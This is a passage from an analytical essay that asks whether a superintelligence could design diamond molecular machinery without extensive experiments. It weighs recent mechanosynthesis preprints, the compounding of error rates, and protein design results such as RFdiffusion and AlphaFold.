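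All three papers are preprints from one company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues say their underlying data are not public. Most of the work took place at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, though 100 of the 163 silicon removals were at 77 kelvin. Nobody has yet shown the same control at room temperature.

### Applying the four premises

Premise 1, that scientists know the laws, is hardly in dispute here. Smalley, Jones and Drexler all accept the same quantum mechanics.

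Premise 2 requires the particular facts, and some of these became available only recently, through the new experiments. When Blue and colleagues removed one silicon atom, its neighbours kept switching between several arrangements even at 4 kelvin. When they removed two atoms from adjacent rows, the surface formed a new pair of bonded atoms across the gap. In another case, the surface appeared to rearrange while the microscope was scanning it. Such changes support Jones's warning about surfaces, although the carbon pairs that Cowie and colleagues placed on hydrogen-covered silicon stayed in place for days or weeks.

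The published record now contains a few such facts about silicon at low temperatures, but no comparable measurements for Freitas and Merkle's diamond reactions. A superintelligence would have to calculate those values, so premise 2 holds for diamond machinery only if premise 3 does.

The accuracy that premise 3 requires depends on the reaction. Suppose a machine at room temperature must choose the wrong one of two reactions less than once in a billion times. If heat alone determines the outcome, the energy barrier to the wrong reaction must be higher than the barrier to the right one by about

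kT × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.54 eV

Quantum calculations that are practical to run often get reaction energy barriers wrong by 0.1 or 0.2 eV. A designer could tolerate that error by using only reactions whose calculated barriers are 0.8 eV lower than those of competing reactions. If the difference were only 0.05 eV, the same error could make the wrong reaction appear favoured. More accurate methods exist, but the computing required by one standard method rises with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size takes 128 times as much computing.

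To leave the carbon pair behind, the tool had to break the bond between carbon and germanium rather than the new bond between carbon and silicon. In both preprints' calculations, the germanium bond was slightly stronger, so bond strengths alone gave the wrong prediction. Blue and colleagues say that this small difference and the limits of their model made the products hard to predict. Cowie and colleagues also simulated the whole movement, and that simulation gave the right product. However, they published it together with the experimental result, so it wasn't a blind prediction.

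The silicon-removing tool is better evidence for Drexler's method. Blue and colleagues expected that replacing the germanium atom with carbon would make the tool keep its carbon pair and pull silicon out. They also shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in every attempt, so a rough calculation with a larger margin was enough to choose a better design. A superintelligence could look for thousands of reactions with large margins. Freitas and Merkle's calculations suggest that a few dozen reactions might be enough to build diamond, but nobody has tested the full set.

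Calculated energies don't cover every cause of failure. Removing a hydrogen atom releases 2 eV, and the calculated barrier disappears when the tool is close enough, yet one attempt in 28 failed. Cowie and colleagues failed in 24 of 351 attempts across four kinds of carbon addition. In nine failures the tool had taken a hydrogen atom instead, perhaps because it bent, because it was slightly out of line, or because the hydrogen crossed by a quantum effect. Another eleven left one-off features they couldn't explain.

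Premise 4 is the least supported by the evidence. Building two four-carbon chains side by side takes four additions, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If the failures are independent, the eight-atom structure would be built correctly about 70% of the time. In his 1981 paper, Drexler imagined a computer element of about 10⁸ atoms. If a machine placed the atoms individually, it would need an error rate of about one in a billion for a 90% chance of making no mistakes. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

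Drexler's answer to this was that a machine could inspect its work and reject faulty parts. The remaining error rate would be roughly the original rate times the share of faults that the inspection misses. A machine that makes mistakes 7% of the time and misses one in a thousand of them would leave seven errors per 100,000 parts. More rounds of checking could reduce that further, and cells in some species copy DNA with only about one error per 10¹¹ letters. Blue and colleagues demonstrated a simple correction by removing a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step. Designers can also include spare parts.

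Such a low error rate would be hard to measure in advance. To show with 95% confidence that errors occur less than once in a billion operations, someone would need to observe about three billion operations without an error. That would take about 57,000 years at one operation every ten minutes, but only 50 minutes at the million operations a second that Drexler envisages. Until a fast machine exists, a designer would have to rely on a calculated error rate or build in enough checking to make the rate less important.

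### Starting with proteins or DNA

Premises 2 and 4 are more likely to hold for the protein route, because biologists have measured so many proteins. Drexler wrote in 1981 that anyone who denied his conclusion had to believe that protein design would stay infeasible, that complex machines can't be made of proteins, or that protein machines can't build a second generation from other materials.

The first belief is now known to be false. In 2023, designers using the program RFdiffusion reported that 19% of the proteins they tested bound to their intended targets. At a similar success rate, a superintelligence that sent a laboratory twenty designs would have about a 99% chance of at least one binding, if successes were independent. That rate is high for proteins nobody had made before, although binding is much easier than working as part of a machine.

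Cells disprove the second belief, though artificial machines of this kind are still simple. In 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA arm that electric fields could swing to chosen positions within milliseconds. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* (2020) describes a smaller arm that moves a short protein fragment between two sites. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) says the practical use of molecular machines to drive chemical reactions is still at the "proof of concept stage".

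Nobody has tested the third belief by getting a protein or DNA machine to build a stiff machine out of something like diamond. Soft arms jitter more than stiff ones, and proteins usually need water, which would react with many tools that work in a vacuum. Drexler suggested that a protein could shield the reaction site from water, as some enzymes do. A superintelligence might well design working protein machines from existing data, but whether it could use them to make diamond machinery depends on reactions that have hardly been measured.

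### One attempt or many

Some researchers who have tried to do this chemistry think a long cycle of building and testing is unavoidable. They say reactions that looked reliable in simulation have failed in the laboratory because the practical simulation methods left out important interactions. An AI could invent a faster method, but it would have only the few published results to check it against. Many different methods might fit those results and still predict different outcomes for the next reaction.

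Others reply that people said much the same about protein folding. In work published in 2008, Yudkowsky described an AI that used designed proteins to build nanotechnology, and critics doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold has since shown that an AI can predict the shapes of many proteins without simulating every atom. How much computation a known method needs is therefore weak evidence about how much the best possible method would need.

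The comparison with AlphaFold only partly supports the defenders' case. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured structures, while the three preprints from Ottawa report success counts for 739 operations, almost all done on silicon with two tools. A superintelligence would need less data if it could calculate the right answers from quantum mechanics, but AlphaFold's success isn't evidence that it could. On present evidence, designing diamond machinery without experiments looks very unlikely to work. It is more reasonable to expect the protein stage to work within a few attempts.

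Defenders also argue that tests at this scale needn't take long. Drexler (2015), in *Molecular Additive Manufacturing*, says that positional control "can enable fast experimental cycle times". Protein designers already test many designs in parallel. In 2017 Gabriel Rocklin, David Baker and colleagues reported testing more than 15,000 small designed proteins. They used the results to improve their methods over several rounds, raising the share of stable designs from 6% to 47%. A superintelligence might complete a programme like that in weeks instead of years, but it would still need thousands of new measurements.

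Parallel testing is harder for diamond machinery because someone must first build the instruments. The Ottawa group has to prepare clean silicon probes, deposit its tool molecules in a vacuum and cool everything to very low temperatures. Machines that could copy themselves could run huge numbers of tests, but the experiments needed to build the first one would have to be done without them.

A finished machine might also do some of the experiments itself. The Ottawa researchers push a tool a little further each time and look for a change, instead of calculating exactly how far to push it. An automated machine could do the same for each part it made, so its designer could leave some quantities unknown and let the machine find them. Like the switch on the GPS test satellite, this would postpone some experiments, not eliminate them.

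Researchers could test part of this dispute now. Before a laboratory tries a new tool, an AI system could predict from the tool's structure how often each reaction will occur. If its predictions stayed accurate for new tools and surfaces, that would be good evidence that it could skip many of the tests. Reactions with nearly equal bond energies would be the most informative, because a rough calculation can't predict their outcomes.
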